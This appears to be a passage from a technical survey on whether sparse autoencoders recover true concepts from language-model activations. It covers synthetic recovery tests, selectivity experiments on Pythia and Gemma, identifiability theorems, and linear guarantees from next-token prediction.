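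### Tests with known features

Researchers can compare learned features with the true ones if they generate the activations themselves. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) reports such a test with 256 true features, each a random direction in a 64-dimensional space. Each feature was normally active in one in 32 examples, with a strength between 1 and 2. In some settings, a "child" feature could be active only when its "parent" was, as "dog" implies "animal". This tests whether an SAE merges the two into one direction.

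Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs, 20 for each of ten combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and dictionary size. None of them recovered all 256 true directions, which required a separate learned direction for each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Across all 200 SAEs, only 215 of 51,200 possible single-feature matches occurred (0.42 percent). Depending on the setting, the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest learned direction, compared with about 0.34 for random directions.

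None of the SAEs merged two features either, but a learned direction counted as a merger only if it lay almost exactly between two true ones. Most of the learned directions mixed three or more true features, so they did not count as mergers even though they did not separate the true features.

Despite this, reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the setting without parents and children, about 8 true features were active at a time, but the SAEs used about 123. Since 64 independent directions are enough to build any vector in this space, an SAE with 123 active features can reconstruct the data well without finding the true directions.

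The true features were probably recoverable in principle. Any 16 random directions in 64 dimensions are linearly independent, which is the main condition of the dictionary-learning theorem for eight active concepts. The failure therefore seems to come from the training objective and the simple encoder. Plascencia doubled the training time for one setting and applied a more common optimization method to all 165 planned settings, but these changes made almost no difference. Dictionary size had the largest effect. With 512 learned features instead of 256, the share of true features with a match rose from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. All the SAEs used the basic ReLU design, so other designs might do better.

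In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences in which they controlled four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Most features were informative about only one of the four concepts, and linear classifiers could recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. But the information about a concept was usually spread out, and a classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the SAEs identify these concepts up to a linear map but not up to permutation and sign. As with other split concepts, one-to-one matching would name only one of the ten or so features, so letting features share a name would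 work better.

The researchers also changed features to see how the model's later activations changed. They selected the feature most correlated with a concept, set it to five times its highest normal value and used classifiers to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept value by the total effect on values of the other three concepts. For ReLU SAEs trained on weakly correlated concepts, the average score was 0.29 on Pythia-70M and 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs scored 0.84 and 0.45 on the same two models.

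A score of 0.29 means that the unintended effects add up to more than three times the intended one. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so on average each changes by somewhat less than half as much as the intended value. This is a large side effect for features that looked specific to one concept when the researchers measured only correlations. When two features changed at once, their effects on a concept added up, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

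### Conditions that would separate the features

In 2022, before most work on SAEs, Tobias Leemann and colleagues argued in *When Are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that methods for finding concepts in trained networks should come with identifiability guarantees. They showed that classical methods such as independent component analysis can recover independent, non-Gaussian concepts from a network's internal vectors, and proposed two methods for dependent concepts in images. Later results rely more on sparsity.

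Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three of the five concepts change in this pair, and nobody has to record which ones. If activations are linear in the concepts, subtracting one activation vector from the other removes every concept that stayed the same, so the autoencoder has to represent only the differences.

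The first stage of the proof assumes that the concepts that can change have linearly independent directions, and that the observed changes cover all of these concepts. An autoencoder that reconstructs the differences perfectly then recovers the changes up to an invertible linear map. The second stage requires the learned changes to be as sparse as the true ones. This rules out a rotation, which would turn a change in one concept into a change in two learned variables. To leave only permutation and scaling undetermined, the data must meet a further condition: for every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the others. This condition fails if, for example, colour and texture always change together.

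The guarantee applies when the learner knows how many concepts can change and how many change in an average pair, but these numbers are rarely known for real text. In practice, Joshi and colleagues also replace the count of changed concepts with the sum of their absolute changes, because a count is hard to optimize. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, this method was among the best SAEs at finding features correlated with the concepts, but its average selectivity with weakly correlated concepts was only 0.29 on Pythia-70M and 0.37 on Gemma-2-2B.

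*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives conditions for ordinary activations without pairs. It proves that two SAEs have nearly the same directions and feature values, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct almost every input with a small error and three further conditions hold:

- For any two inputs, the directions active in either one must be close to perpendicular.
- Features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
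- The values of the active features must vary over a range.

The dictionary with "blue", "square" and "blue square" violates the condition on directions, because the third direction is a combination of the other two. For the same reason, two SAEs with this dictionary can assign different feature values to the same input, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41). Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even if every run learns exactly the same directions.

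They then changed the TopK design in three stages, first allowing negative feature values, then adding a penalty for directions that are far from perpendicular, and finally replacing the encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. The table shows how closely separate runs agreed after matching. "Directions" is the average absolute cosine similarity, and "active sets" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

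| Design | Directions, artificial data | Active sets, artificial data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Active sets, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the full design was almost perfectly reproducible, though TopK was at a disadvantage there because the artificial strengths could be negative. On Pythia-160M, the full design was slightly less reproducible than ordinary TopK, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The theorem's premise is also far from satisfied, because even this design left about 15 percent of the activations' squared length unexplained.

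Peng and colleagues assume that a true dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K active concepts, and that no small group of its directions is nearly dependent. They prove that if every combination of K concepts occurs in enough different proportions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many active features to describe them exactly.

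This excludes features such as "blue square" only if the strengths of the two concepts vary separately. If an object can be slightly blue and very square, the single direction (0.71, 0.71) cannot reconstruct it. But if both concepts are always either absent or present at full strength, every blue square produces the same vector, and the combined feature reconstructs them all exactly. The theorems of Joshi and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues also assume strengths that vary over a range. As stated, none of the three results covers yes-or-no concepts with a fixed strength, which might include tense or voice.

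### Why a linear guarantee is enough for probing but not for matching

For language models, we can derive a guarantee from the way they predict the next token. The model computes a vector r(x) from the text x and has a fixed vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y) − g(y₀)) · r(x).

If two models make the same predictions for every text, the left side is the same for both. If the differences between token vectors also span the whole space in each model, we can solve these equations for r(x) and show that an invertible linear map relates the two models' vectors.

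Predictions alone cannot determine which concepts an entry of r(x) represents, because replacing r(x) with A r(x) and g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y) leaves every probability the same for any invertible matrix A. Even in a perfectly trained model, the first entry of r(x) could therefore be any mixture of concepts.

Yuhang Liu and colleagues connect these vectors to concepts in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025). They assume that discrete concepts generate the text and claim that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict the next token approximately learns the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text, up to an invertible linear map. The result applies to the vector from which the model computes its predictions, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers.

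Suppose that the log-odds are 2 for past tense and −1 for positive sentiment, and that the model stores their sum and difference, 1 and 3. A linear probe can recover both concepts, because half the sum of the two entries is 2 and half their difference is −1. Matching each concept to a single entry fails, because both entries mix tense and sentiment.

The probe needs labels to find the right combination. For an activation vector with 768 entries, it must learn 768 weights and a constant for each concept, which generally takes 769 labelled examples even when the values are noise-free. With identification up to permutation and scaling, two examples per concept would be enough once the matching was known. A probe can need fewer than 769 examples if only a few entries matter, but the linear guarantee does not imply that only a few do.
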